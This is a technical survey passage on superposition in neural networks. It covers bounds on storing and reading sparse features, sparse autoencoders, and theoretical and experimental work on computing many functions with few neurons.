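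Averaging over all pairs gives the Welch bound, which says that the largest overlap among $n$ directions in $m$ dimensions is at least $\sqrt{(n-m)/(m(n-1))}$. For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the bound is only 0.03, but the squared overlaps of a direction with all the others add up to 9 on average. If every feature were active with a random sign, the interference would therefore have nine times the variance of the signal. With only ten active features, the interference would typically be about a tenth of the signal's size.

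This bound follows from linear algebra and holds for any directions of length 1. Trained networks can avoid it by shortening some directions or dropping features. The bound is also on overlap rather than error, and how much error an overlap causes depends on the decoder.

### Reading by optimization

The three directions at 120 degrees show how much a better decoder can help. When the first two features are active with value 1, a ReLU reads each as 0.5. The three directions add up to zero, so the lists of feature values that produce this activation vector are exactly those of the form $(1+t, 1+t, t)$. If features cannot be negative, $t$ is at least 0, so a decoder that searches for the list with the smallest sum finds the correct values, $(1, 1, 0)$.

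Compressed sensing uses the same idea on a large scale. Given $h = Wf$, the decoder looks for the list $f'$ that minimizes $\sum_i |f'_i|$ among all lists with $Wf' = h$. Computers can solve this problem, called basis pursuit, efficiently. In 2006 Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao, and separately David Donoho, showed that it can recover every $k$-sparse list exactly (a list with at most $k$ nonzero entries) when $m$ is about

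$$k \log(n/k).$$

This is roughly the logarithm of the number of ways to choose $k$ features out of $n$, so the width grows with the information needed to identify which features are active.

The guarantee requires a suitable $W$. The usual condition is the restricted isometry property, which means that $W$ nearly preserves the length of every sparse vector. In symbols, $W$ has this property at sparsity $s$ with constant $\delta_s < 1$ if

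$$(1-\delta_s)\|f\|^2 \;\leq\; \|Wf\|^2 \;\leq\; (1+\delta_s)\|f\|^2$$

for every $f$ with at most $s$ nonzero entries. To recover $k$ features, one needs it at sparsity $2k$. If two different $k$-sparse lists gave the same activation vector, $W$ would send their difference to zero, and that difference has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. For basis pursuit to succeed, it is enough that $\delta_{2k} < \sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.41$, a classical condition that Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, applies to neural networks. Random directions satisfy it with high probability at a width of about $k \log(n/k)$.

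The toy networks of the previous section do not have this property. When both features in an opposite pair are active with equal values, they cancel completely, so the property already fails at $s = 2$. These networks still do well because such inputs are rare.

Neural networks may also break the assumption that features are decoded by solving an optimization problem, since a single layer does not solve one. Vompa points out that a transformer can in principle run an iterative decoding algorithm over several layers, but trained models may not have learned the weights to do so.

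### Reading with one weighted sum

A neuron in the next layer takes a single weighted sum of the activations $h$. Garg and colleagues asked how wide a layer must be if every feature has to be readable this way. The layer writes each feature $i$ along a direction $w_i$, and a vector $v_i$, which may differ from $w_i$, reads it. For every $k$-sparse list $f$ of feature values between −1 and 1, the reading $v_i \cdot h$ must be within $\varepsilon$ of $f_i$.

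The coin-flip argument gives a sufficient width. If $v_i = w_i$ and every overlap is below $\varepsilon/k$, the total error stays below $\varepsilon$, because at most $k$ features interfere at once. Setting $\mu = \varepsilon/k$ in the earlier formula gives a width proportional to $k^2 \log n$ for a fixed $\varepsilon$.

The harder part was to show that no cleverer choice of vectors does much better. Garg and colleagues proved that the width must be at least a constant times

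$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{n}{k}.$$

The proof uses the matrix of all dot products $v_i \cdot w_j$, which has rank at most $m$ and diagonal entries close to 1. By a theorem of Noga Alon, if $m$ is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair with an overlap above $\varepsilon/k$. Turán's theorem from graph theory then implies that there are so many such pairs that some reading vector overlaps this strongly with at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of those overlaps have the same sign. When exactly $k$ features with same-sign overlaps are active, with equal values, the errors add up to more than $\varepsilon$.

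For 10,000 features with 10 active at once, using natural logarithms and ignoring constants, the rates are:

| Decoder | Inputs it must handle | Width | For $n$ = 10,000, $k$ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization | Every $k$-sparse list | $k\log(n/k)$ | 69 |
| One weighted sum per feature | Every $k$-sparse list | between $(k^2/\log k)\log(n/k)$ and $k^2\log n$ | 300 to 921 |
| One weighted sum per feature, random directions | One fixed set of $k$ active features, with high probability | $k\log n$ | 92 |

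The figures 69 and 300 are consistent because the two rates describe different decoders. A narrow layer can contain enough information to determine every feature even though no single weighted sum extracts it.

The last row is Vompa's result. If the set of active features is fixed before the directions are drawn at random, the interference is a sum of about $k$ random terms that largely cancel. In the worst case, all $k$ terms point the same way, which is unlikely for a set fixed in advance. But there are more than $10^{33}$ ways to choose 10 features out of 10,000, so in some of those sets the terms will add up instead of largely cancelling.

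The constants matter a great deal. For an error of at most ½, the coin-flip argument requires about 14,700 dimensions to cover every set of ten features. That is more than the number of features, so the guarantee is useless at this size. Vompa's formula gives about 1,160 dimensions for covering one given set with 99% probability.

Which result better describes a real network depends on the network's inputs. The worst case includes combinations of features that may never occur in text, so a network may not need to handle many of them. Vompa's calculation assumes that the directions are independent of which features occur together. Training may well break that assumption, which could make features easier or harder to read back.

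Adding a bias and a ReLU to each reading does not change the lower bound when features are either on or off and the decoder must detect which are on. The ReLU's output increases with the weighted sum, so if the output separates "on" from "off", some threshold on the sum does too. The ReLU made superposition worthwhile in the previous section, where the network minimized its average loss and could fail on rare inputs. The lower bound applies to decoders that must succeed on every input.

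### A cap on superposition in the toy model

A lower bound on width is also an upper bound on the number of features. Elhage and colleagues used this in an appendix to their 2022 paper, for a slightly more general version of their network,

$$T(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 W_1 x - b).$$

If $T(x)$ is always within a small distance of $x$ and $W_1$ has the restricted isometry property, then $m$ must be at least a constant times $k \log(n/k)$.

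The proof turns the network into a compressed-sensing algorithm. Someone who has only the compressed vector $h = W_1 x$ can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 h - b)$, which is close to $x$. If the error is small compared with the active values, the $k$ largest entries of the result show which features are active. This leaves only $k$ unknown values, which the equations $W_1 x' = h$ determine. Khanh Do Ba, Piotr Indyk, Eric Price and David Woodruff had already proved that no stable recovery method can work with fewer than about $k \log(n/k)$ measurements, so the network needs at least about that many dimensions.

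The cap in this theorem comes mostly from the assumption that $W_1$ has the restricted isometry property. With a small enough constant, that property guarantees stable recovery by optimization, so a matrix that has it needs about $k\log(n/k)$ rows whatever the rest of the network does. Opposite pairs violate the property, so the theorem does not strictly apply to many of the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained. They describe the connection as "not entirely straightforward". The cap is best read as a limit on networks that reliably recover every sparse input, which is a stricter standard than low average loss.

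At first the cap looks very loose. If $k$ stays at 10 and the constant is 1, then solving $m = k\ln(n/k)$ for $n$ gives $n = k e^{m/k}$, so every ten extra dimensions make room for 2.7 times as many features. But in the toy model each feature is active with a fixed probability $p$, so about $k = pn$ features are active at once. Substituting this gives

$$m \geq C\,p\,n \ln(1/p), \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \leq \frac{m}{C\,p\ln(1/p)},$$

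where $C$ is the constant in the bound. For a given $p$, the number of features is now at most proportional to $m$. With $C = 1$, the limit is about 22 features per dimension at $p = 0.01$ and about 145 at $p = 0.001$. Doubling the width only doubles the limit, because every added feature also makes the inputs more crowded.

Elhage and colleagues called this good news for anyone who hopes to eliminate superposition, but noted that the cap still rises steeply as features become sparser. In real networks, $p$ surely differs between features. If wider networks mostly add increasingly rare features, $k$ may hardly grow as $n$ increases, and the exponential version would be more accurate.

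### When the directions are unknown

So far we have assumed that the decoder is given $W$. An interpretability researcher sees only activation vectors and has to infer both the directions and the feature values. The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field studied this problem in 1996 as a model of vision. They looked for a set of small image patterns that could reproduce any patch of a natural photograph by combining only a few patterns at a time. The patterns they found were short, oriented edges, much like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

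Their method alternates between finding sparse values for the current directions and adjusting the directions to reduce the remaining error. Elhage and colleagues remark that neuroscientists tend to treat neurons as the sparse code for an input, while interpretability researchers look for a sparse code underlying the neurons' activity.

The earliest claim of superposition in artificial networks known to Elhage and colleagues came from this approach. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) studied word embeddings, which assign a single vector to each word. "Tie" can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. They argued that its vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have if each were a separate word. They also proved, under a simple random model of text, that each weight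 is the frequency of its sense.

To test this, they merged randomly chosen pairs of words into artificial ambiguous words and retrained the embeddings. With 1,000 merged pairs and GloVe, a standard embedding method, the new vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the predicted sums (1 would mean the same direction). With 30,000 pairs, the average fell to 0.77.

The vector for "tie" is not enough to identify the word's senses, because infinitely many sets of vectors add up to it. Arora and colleagues solved this by analyzing all words together, looking for about 2,000 shared directions such that each word's vector is a sum of only a few. The clothing sense of "tie" then has to use the same direction as "shoe" and "jacket". A layer in a language model is different because its features switch on and off with the input, whereas a word's embedding is fixed and always contains all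 its senses.

A set of feature directions is identifiable if no other set explains the data equally well, apart from harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling the features. Sparsity makes this possible. If two features in a plane are rarely active together, most of the activation vectors lie along two lines, which are the feature directions. If the directions were perpendicular and both features were always active, with normally distributed values of equal variance, the vectors would form a round cloud in which no direction stands out.

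### Sparse autoencoders on known features

A popular method for learning directions is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on another network's activations. Its encoder multiplies the activation vector by a matrix and applies a ReLU, which gives a long list of numbers called latents. Its decoder multiplies each latent by a learned direction and adds the results to reconstruct the original vector. Training penalizes the reconstruction error. It often also penalizes the sum of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero.

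Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the company Conjecture, tested the method on data whose true features they knew. They chose a set of feature directions, generated data as sparse combinations of them, and trained an autoencoder with the sparsity penalty. They report, in a comment included in Elhage and colleagues' paper, that the learned directions were almost identical to the true ones. They also tried to estimate the number of features from the data, for example by counting latents that never became active and comparing autoencoders of different sizes, and found signs that this could work. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive.

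The toy data had exactly the structure that the method assumes, so the test was favorable, but the method could still have failed it. Theorists have since looked for conditions that guarantee success. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features are identifiable, even when their number is unknown, under conditions that include a limit on how many are active at once and nearly perpendicular directions. Correlated features can break the condition on directions.

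The negative results also depend on their assumptions. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied autoencoders with no biases, no sparsity penalty and the same directions in the encoder and decoder. They proved that if the true directions form opposite pairs or polygons, those directions minimize the autoencoder's loss, but the values it reads can still be wrong. In one of their examples, the first of three features has its own dimension and the other two form an opposite pair. If the true values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the autoencoder reads 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the most active feature gets a lower value than the least active one. They proved full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every input has at most one active feature.

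In this example, the list (0.5, 0.2, 0) produces exactly the same activation vector as (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), so no decoder, including the autoencoder, can recover which of them the layer had stored. The information was lost when the layer compressed three active features into two dimensions.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) found in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the method itself can fail, because an autoencoder can reconstruct its data perfectly without learning a single true feature. For example, four latents can read along $u_1$, $-u_1$, $u_2$ and $-u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are any two perpendicular directions in a plane. Within each opposite pair, the ReLU keeps whichever reading is positive, so together the latents reconstruct every vector in the plane, whatever the true features are.

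A sparsity penalty can rule this solution out. If a true feature of value 1 lies halfway between $u_1$ and $u_2$, two latents are active at 0.71 each, for a sum of 1.41, while a single latent along the feature's own direction would need an activation of only 1. The theorems of Tang and colleagues leave out this penalty, although they cover autoencoders that enforce sparsity by keeping only the few largest latents. The theorems also rely on an approximation for features so sparse that, on average, no more than one is active per input.

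Training can also get stuck. In another example from Tang and colleagues, there are two perpendicular features and two latents, and only the latent with the larger activation may be active. One latent responds to both features and reconstructs their average, while the other is never active. As long as the first latent keeps responding to both features, adjusting the encoder alone or the decoder alone cannot lower the loss. The inactive latent resembles the "dead" latents researchers often find in practice. Tang and colleagues propose fixing some of the learned directions to known features, which helps only if researchers already know some features.

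Even with the right directions, an ordinary sparse autoencoder reads each latent with one weighted sum and a ReLU, so the limits that Garg and colleagues proved apply to its encoder. Vompa therefore built a version that refines its first estimate in several steps, each using the part of the activation vector not yet explained. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises the same concern about simple encoders. It adds that unique recovery from noisy data needs directions with low overlap or a condition like restricted isometry, and that researchers still understand little about whether the directions autoencoders learn meet these conditions.

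## Can a layer compute more functions than it has neurons?

The theorems on storage are about values that a layer already holds, but a network also has to compute new features from old ones. For example, if one feature represents whether a text is in French and another whether it is about cooking, a later layer may need a feature for French texts about cooking. This is the logical AND of the first two features, which is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise.

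Storing two values, however accurately, does not compute their AND. For inputs $a$ and $b$ that are each 0 or 1, the best approximation from a weighted sum plus a constant is $(a+b)/2 - 1/4$, which is off by 1/4 in all four cases. A single ReLU neuron computes the AND exactly, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, but doing this for every pair among a thousand features would take 499,500 neurons. A layer performs computation in superposition when it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. The toy models described so far did little of this, since most of them only had to reproduce their inputs.

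### Every AND from one layer

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, found a way to make the AND of every pair of inputs readable from far fewer neurons than there are pairs. They call the task universal AND. The inputs are $n$ features with values 0 or 1, and at most $k$ of them are 1 at once. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so its value is

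$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{number of active inputs in its subset} - 1).$$

A neuron stays at zero until at least two of its inputs are active, and its value doesn't show which two. To read the AND of inputs $i$ and $j$, one therefore averages the values of all the neurons that connect to both.

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron connects to each input with probability 0.1. Any two inputs $i$ and $j$ then share about 10,000 × 0.1² = 100 neurons. If only $i$ and $j$ are active, all 100 of these neurons have the value 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so their average is 1. If only $i$ and an unrelated input are active, just the 10 or so shared neurons that also connect to the unrelated input have the value 1, so the average is about 0.1. If only two unrelated inputs are active, the average is about 0.01.

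Some of these readings are worse than others by chance. There are about a billion ways to choose a pair, one of its members and one unrelated input, and by a rough estimate the worst choice gives a reading of about a third, so a cutoff at ½ still separates every true AND from every false one. The layer has more neurons than inputs, so it does not compress its inputs, but it makes about 50 ANDs readable per neuron.

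The arrangement depends on sparsity. When $i$ is active and $j$ is not, every further active input adds about 0.1 to the reading. With ten active inputs, a false AND reads about 0.9 and a true one about 1.8, so both exceed the cutoff of ½. Connecting each neuron to fewer inputs would help, because the error from each unrelated input is roughly the probability of a connection. But if this probability falls much below $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of neurons, some pairs of inputs will share no neurons.

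The proof sets the probability to $\log^2 n/\sqrt{m}$, so that each pair shares about $\log^4 n$ neurons. For a fixed $k$, Hänni and colleagues bound the error by about $\log^4 n/\sqrt{m}$. Keeping it below $\varepsilon$ then takes a width of about

$$m = \frac{\log^8 n}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For large enough $n$, this is tiny compared with the number of pairs, which grows as $n^2$. But Shi and colleagues point out that with logarithms to base 2, $\log^8 n$ is about $2.5 \times 10^{10}$ for a million features. An error of 0.1 multiplies this by 100, to $2.5 \times 10^{12}$ neurons. There are only $5 \times 10^{11}$ pairs, so if the hidden constant is 1, using one neuron per pair would take fewer neurons. The example with 10,000 neurons suggests that the construction starts to save neurons with far fewer features than the proof can guarantee.

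The same method works for ANDs of more than two inputs. For an AND of $r$ inputs, the bias is $-(r-1)$ and the connections are denser. Any logical function of a few inputs is a weighted sum of such ANDs and the inputs themselves, so these functions become readable too. For example, XOR ("exactly one of $a$ and $b$") equals $a + b$ minus twice their AND.

### Random layers already do this

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer makes all the ANDs readable even when its weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution and its biases are all zero. To read the AND of $i$ and $j$, one adds the activations of the neurons in which the two inputs have weights of the same sign and subtracts the activations of those in which the signs differ.

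This works because of the bend in the ReLU. Suppose both inputs are active and the weights have variance 1. In neurons where the two weights have the same sign, they reinforce each other, and the average value after the ReLU is about 0.80. In the other neurons they partly cancel, and the average is about 0.33. The signal is the difference between these averages. If $j$ is inactive, its weight doesn't affect the neuron's value, so the two groups sorted by its sign have the same average and cancel. The remaining error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$. With 10,000 neurons and two active inputs, it is typically about 0.04.

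Researchers often study language models with linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations trained to detect some property. A probe can succeed even if the rest of the model never uses the property, because a random layer makes an enormous number of ANDs readable, most of which later layers don't need. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Sam Marks found that probes could read the XOR of seemingly arbitrary pairs of features in language models. They also caution that some of the features found by sparse autoencoders may play no part in the model's computation.

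### Chaining layers together

So far, each input has had its own dimension. In a deep network, one layer's inputs are another layer's outputs, and if those are in superposition, the layer has to compute with noisy values.

A rough calculation gives an upper limit on the number of features for a given width. Suppose $n$ features lie along random directions in $m$ dimensions. Each active feature disturbs the reading of every other feature by about $1/\sqrt{m}$. A neuron that connects to a fraction $q$ of the features adds up $qn$ of these disturbances. Their signs are random, so their total is about $\sqrt{qn/m}$. To keep this total below 1, $qn$ must be smaller than $m$. But $q$ can't be much smaller than $1/\sqrt{m}$, for the reason given above, so $n$ can't be much larger than $m^{3/2}$. Equivalently, the width $m$ must be at least about $n^{2/3}$.

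The paper's abstract gives this rate for superposed inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem in the main text gives a smaller width, about $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon^2$, and the paper does not explain the difference. The result for deep networks uses $n^{2/3}$.

That result is about Boolean circuits, which are layers of logic gates that each take one or two binary values and output one. A circuit is $k$-sparse on an input if at most $k$ values are 1 at every layer. This restriction matters because ten active features make 45 pairwise ANDs true, so a circuit that kept them all would soon have too many 1s to be sparse.

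A network could use one layer of neurons for each layer of the circuit, but the small errors in the readings might then grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues therefore put an error-correction layer after each computing layer. It relies on the fact that the correct values are whole numbers. The function

$$3\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x - ⅓) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - ⅔)\big)$$

is 0 for any $x$ below ⅓ and 1 for any $x$ above ⅔, so it cleans up a noisy 0 or 1. Adding shifted copies gives a staircase that rounds any value between −2 and 2, provided it is within ⅓ of a whole number.

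The correction layer first takes a rough reading of every feature. It then writes each active feature as a pattern of +1s and −1s across a random set of about $\sqrt{m/k}$ neurons, and rounds every neuron's value. If the noise in a neuron is below ⅓, rounding removes it completely, leaving only the interference from small overlaps between the new patterns. This works as long as $n$ stays below about $m^{3/2}$.

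A network that alternates the two kinds of layer can compute a sparse circuit with $n$ gates per layer at a width of about $n^{2/3}k^2$, again ignoring logarithmic factors. It needs twice as many layers as the circuit, and it gives the right answer on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs on which the circuit is sparse. The theorem holds for circuits of any depth polynomial in $n$.

Real networks may correct errors too. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel found that small changes to the activations of GPT-2 small, an early language model, barely affect its outputs until the changes reach a certain size. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence of error correction. They also note that real features may not be binary or sparse, and that their whole view of computation could be "thoroughly confused".

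### A limit from counting

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds on how many neurons a network needs to compute in superposition. In their version of the problem, the network must compute a particular list of $n'$ ANDs in a particular order, and both the inputs and the outputs are in superposition.

A basic counting argument gives a lower bound on the number of neurons. With 1,000 inputs and a list of 10,000 pairwise ANDs, there are about $499{,}500^{10{,}000}$ possible lists, or roughly $2^{189{,}000}$. A network with a fixed architecture needs different weights to compute each list, so for most lists the weights must contain at least 189,000 bits. If the network has a single square weight matrix with eight bits per weight, it needs at least 154 neurons.

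In general, specifying the list takes about $n' \log n'$ bits, and a network with a fixed number of layers has about $m^2$ weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the width must be at least a constant times

$$\sqrt{n' \log n'}.$$

So $m$ neurons per layer can compute at most about $m^2/\log m$ functions. This limit holds for any activation function or training method, because the argument doesn't depend on either.

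The bound applies even to a network that only rearranges its features. There are $n!$ ways to reorder $n$ features, so a network that has to carry out any one of them also needs a width of about $\sqrt{n \log n}$. When few features are active, the number of dimensions needed just to store them grows only with $\log n$, so computing with features in superposition requires exponentially more dimensions than storing them.

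Real networks make mistakes, and a network that is allowed mistakes might be able to use the same weights for two similar lists. Adler and Shavit therefore borrowed an idea from error-correcting codes. They considered only lists that give different answers on so many inputs that no single setting of the weights could be accurate enough for two of them. With mistakes allowed, their bound for ordered lists keeps the same form, but if the order of the outputs doesn't matter, the bound falls to a constant times $n'$ bits, without the logarithm.

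Adler and Shavit (ICLR 2026) also found a construction that nearly reaches the limit. It computes every AND without error, using about $\sqrt{n'}\log n'$ neurons and a fixed number of layers.

The main idea is to organize the neurons around outputs. Each AND gets its own random set of neurons, and both of its inputs connect to the whole set. With a bias of −1, these neurons activate when both inputs are on. The network averages over the set, packs the results into a new code, and uses a threshold to remove the remaining noise. In universal AND, by contrast, each input gets a random set of neurons, and the neurons shared by two sets compute the AND of those inputs.

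The better arrangement depends on how many outputs use each input. If an input contributes to thousands of ANDs, giving each AND its own set of neurons would connect that input to a large share of the neurons and cause too much interference. Adler and Shavit therefore use output sets for inputs that appear in at most $n'^{1/4}$ ANDs, input sets for the others, and a third method for ANDs that combine one input of each kind.

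This construction is designed for very sparse inputs. The basic version allows only two active features at a time. Allowing $k$ active features multiplies the number of neurons by about $k\,2^k \log n$, and $k\,2^k$ is 10,240 for ten active features. Some sparsity seems unavoidable, because if a single layer could compute arbitrary lists of ANDs on all inputs, sparse or not, with even slightly fewer neurons than outputs, that would disprove the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a standard assumption in complexity theory.

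### Why the rates differ

The main results are easier to compare side by side:

| Result | Task | Width, ignoring logarithmic factors |
|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues, universal AND | Make all ANDs of $n$ separate inputs readable within $\varepsilon$, for a fixed $k$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Hänni and colleagues, sparse circuits | Compute $n$ chosen gates per layer from superposed inputs, over many layers | $n^{2/3}k^2$ |
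| Adler and Shavit, construction | Compute $n'$ chosen ANDs exactly from superposed inputs, for a fixed $k$ | $\sqrt{n'}$ |
| Adler and Shavit, lower bound | Compute $n'$ chosen ANDs in a fixed order | $\sqrt{n'}$ |

Universal AND makes about $n^2/2$ functions readable with a width that barely grows. This doesn't violate the lower bound, because the layer is the same whichever ANDs one wants. The weights used to read the layer determine which AND is read, and they don't count toward its width. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the layer has 10 million weights, but reading all 499,500 ANDs would take 10,000 weights for each, or about 5 billion in total. If a later layer had to hold all these ANDs as its own features, the reading weights would become part of the network and the counting argument would apply.

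The gap between $n^{2/3}$ and $\sqrt{n'}$ has a different cause. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes it to what each stage passes to the next. The circuits of Hänni and colleagues use approximate linear readings throughout, while Adler and Shavit apply a threshold after every stage. The exponent ⅔ is therefore specific to the first design, and other designs can do better. Ignoring logarithms and constants, 10,000 neurons allow a million gates per layer in the first design and 100 million in the second.

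### Which inputs must come out right?

As with reading features back, a layer that computes ANDs may need to be much wider to succeed on every input than on typical ones. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) works out the difference precisely for a simple setup. A vector with $m$ dimensions stores $n$ features along random directions, and $k$ randomly chosen features are active. Each AND has its own unit, which adds the readings of its two features and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a cutoff. The sum should be 2 if both features are active and 1 if only one is, so the obvious cutoff is 1.5. Width here means $m$, the size of the stored vector, and doesn't include the units that compute the ANDs.

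Li and colleagues considered two standards. One is that the expected number of wrong ANDs goes to zero as the system grows. The other is that the probability of getting every AND right goes to one. For 10,000 features with ten active at once, their formulas give these widths:

| Standard | Cutoff at 1.5 | Best cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors near zero | 1,840 | 1,230 |
| All ANDs right with high probability | 1,660 | 1,150 |

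The formulas become exact only for very large systems, so these figures are approximate. Still, simulations with 1,024 active features out of about a trillion showed a clear transition. Across several kinds of gate with a well-chosen cutoff, at most 3.8% of trials succeeded at 90% of the predicted width, and at least 82.7% succeeded at 120%.

A small expected number of errors is harder to achieve than a high chance of no errors at all, because the ANDs share readings. If the reading of one active feature happens to be much too high, many ANDs that involve it can fail together. This is rare, so it hardly changes the probability of success, but it greatly increases the expected number of errors.

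The paper's title refers to a geometric picture of the same effect. Each pair of one active and one inactive feature is plotted as a point, with the noise in the active reading on one axis and the noise in the inactive reading on the other. Since each active reading appears in many pairs, the points form a grid inside a rectangle. If every pair had independent noise, the most extreme points would instead fill a disc that encloses the rectangle. An AND fails when its two noise values add up to more than the margin, which puts its point beyond a slanted line. This line can cut through the disc without touching the rectangle.

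In an extreme simulation, with 1,024 active features out of $1{,}024^{64}$, all 4,096 trials were correct even though the expected number of errors was about $2.8 \times 10^{19}$. No real network has close to that many features. For the 10,000 features in the table, the two standards differ by about 10%, which is less than the benefit of a better cutoff.

The gap is much larger when the layer must succeed on every input. Li and colleagues proved that, for sparse enough features, the required width then rises from about $k \log n$ to about $k^2 \log n$ with the cutoff at 1.5, much as it does for reading single features.

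They also compared computing the ANDs directly with first reading each feature separately. In the example, separate readings require a stored vector of only about 410 dimensions, compared with 1,150 for direct computation. The ANDs are easy to compute once a threshold has turned each reading into an exact 0 or 1. But thresholding takes one unit per feature, 10,000 in total, so the features are no longer in superposition at that point.

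### Packing whole networks into a larger one

Logic gates are a very simple kind of computation. In 2024, Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel argued that a large network could contain many small networks that each perform an unrelated task, if only a few of them are needed on any input. They also argued that the number that fit depends on how many weights the small networks have rather than how many neurons.

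Their calculation underestimated how errors build up over several layers, and the noise in their construction would have grown too large. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025), by Linda Linsefors and Bushnaq, replaces the construction and reaches much the same conclusion.

Suppose there are $T$ small networks, or circuits, each with $d$ neurons per layer. The large network has $m < Td$ neurons per layer, and at most $k$ circuits are active at once. In the new construction, each small neuron has several copies in the large network, and averaging the copies recovers its value. The construction assigns the copies so that any two small neurons from different circuits share at most one large neuron, which limits how much any circuit can disturb another.

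The most serious noise takes two steps to develop. In the first layer, signals from active circuits leak into the readings of inactive ones. An inactive circuit has no signal of its own, but its weights are still part of the large network. In the second layer, those weights act on the leaked signals and send the results back into the active circuits. With $T$ circuits contributing, the resulting error is about

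$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,T\,d^2}{m^2}},$$

and it grows slowly with each further layer.

If nothing suppressed the noise, errors would grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{Td/m}$ at every layer, which is more than 1 whenever the circuits are in superposition. The construction avoids this by assuming that a small disturbance doesn't switch on an inactive circuit, so neurons that serve only inactive circuits stay on the flat part of the ReLU and pass nothing on. Linsefors and Bushnaq tentatively predict that circuits in real networks will also use only a small fraction of the neurons, since any neuron that lets a signal through also lets noise through.

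If every circuit has to work on every allowed input, the largest number that fit is about

$$T = \frac{m^2}{k^2 d^2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 neurons per layer, circuits of width 10 and ten active at once, this gives 10,000 circuits. Without superposition, there would be room for 1,000. The formula also implies that the small networks together must have fewer weights than the large one, which agrees with the counting argument for ANDs.

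This result has weaker support than the theorems on ANDs. Linsefors and Bushnaq estimate typical errors, and get the worst case by treating the noise as roughly normally distributed. They also assume that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated. Linsefors checked the calculations by building a small example by hand, and found that making it work depended on circuit details that the theory leaves out.

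The delay before the noise appears matters for experiments. A network with a single computing layer can place its inputs wherever is convenient, so it is never exposed to noise that comes back from inactive circuits. Linsefors and Bushnaq suggest adding artificial noise to the inputs of such a network to imitate the conditions in a later layer.

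## Does training find such computations?

People designed the constructions in the previous section by hand, so several groups have trained small networks to see whether training finds anything similar. In the best-known of these experiments, the network seemed at first to compute twice as many functions as it had neurons. A second paper traced the network's success to a quirk of the setup, and a third rebuilt the experiment without the quirk. Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.

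### Absolute values

In the earliest attempt, the 2022 work on toy models, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of every input. Each input was usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. Since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, this takes two neurons per feature if features don't share neurons. With three features and six neurons, the trained network used two separate neurons for each feature.

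They then trained networks with 100 features and 40 neurons. As in the networks that only reproduced their inputs, neurons began to respond to several features once the features were sparse enough, so the network handled more features than it had neurons. At intermediate levels of sparsity, the neurons for the most important features mostly still responded to one feature each. Many neurons had a large weight from one feature and small weights from a few others. Such a neuron would seem to have one meaning to someone who looked only at its strongest activations, as researchers have found with many neurons in language models.

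In one network with only a little sharing, Elhage and colleagues could explain most of the weights. Two features shared a neuron, with input weights such as 2 and −½:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - ½x_2).$$

The output weights were the reciprocals, ½ for the first feature and 2 for the second. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, then $h = 2$. This adds the correct 1 to the first output, but also adds 4 to the second, which should be 0. If only the second feature is active, with value −1, then $h = ½$. This adds the correct 1 to the second output, but also adds ¼ to the first. With weights of equal size, each feature would add 1 to the other's output, so the unequal weights reduce the error in the first output and increase it in the second.

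Another neuron corrects the large error. It is active when the first feature is positive and has a strong negative weight to the second output. If it adds −5 in the example, the second output becomes 4 − 5 = −1, which the output ReLU turns into the correct zero. The network then misses the second feature when both features are active at full strength, but this is rare when features are sparse.

This network clearly computes with shared neurons, but it is hard to say how much it gains from sharing them. Elhage and colleagues point out that the losses at different levels of sparsity are not comparable, because changing the sparsity changes the task.

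### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. If each neuron handled only one feature, the network could compute the ReLU of 50 features perfectly and ignore the rest. Ignoring a feature that is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1 gives an average squared error of 1/6, so ignoring half the features gives 1/12, or about 0.083, per active feature. The trained network did better, with an error of about 0.06, and treated all the features similarly. Braun and colleagues took this as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons. They wanted such a network as a test case for methods that split a network's weights into separate mechanisms.

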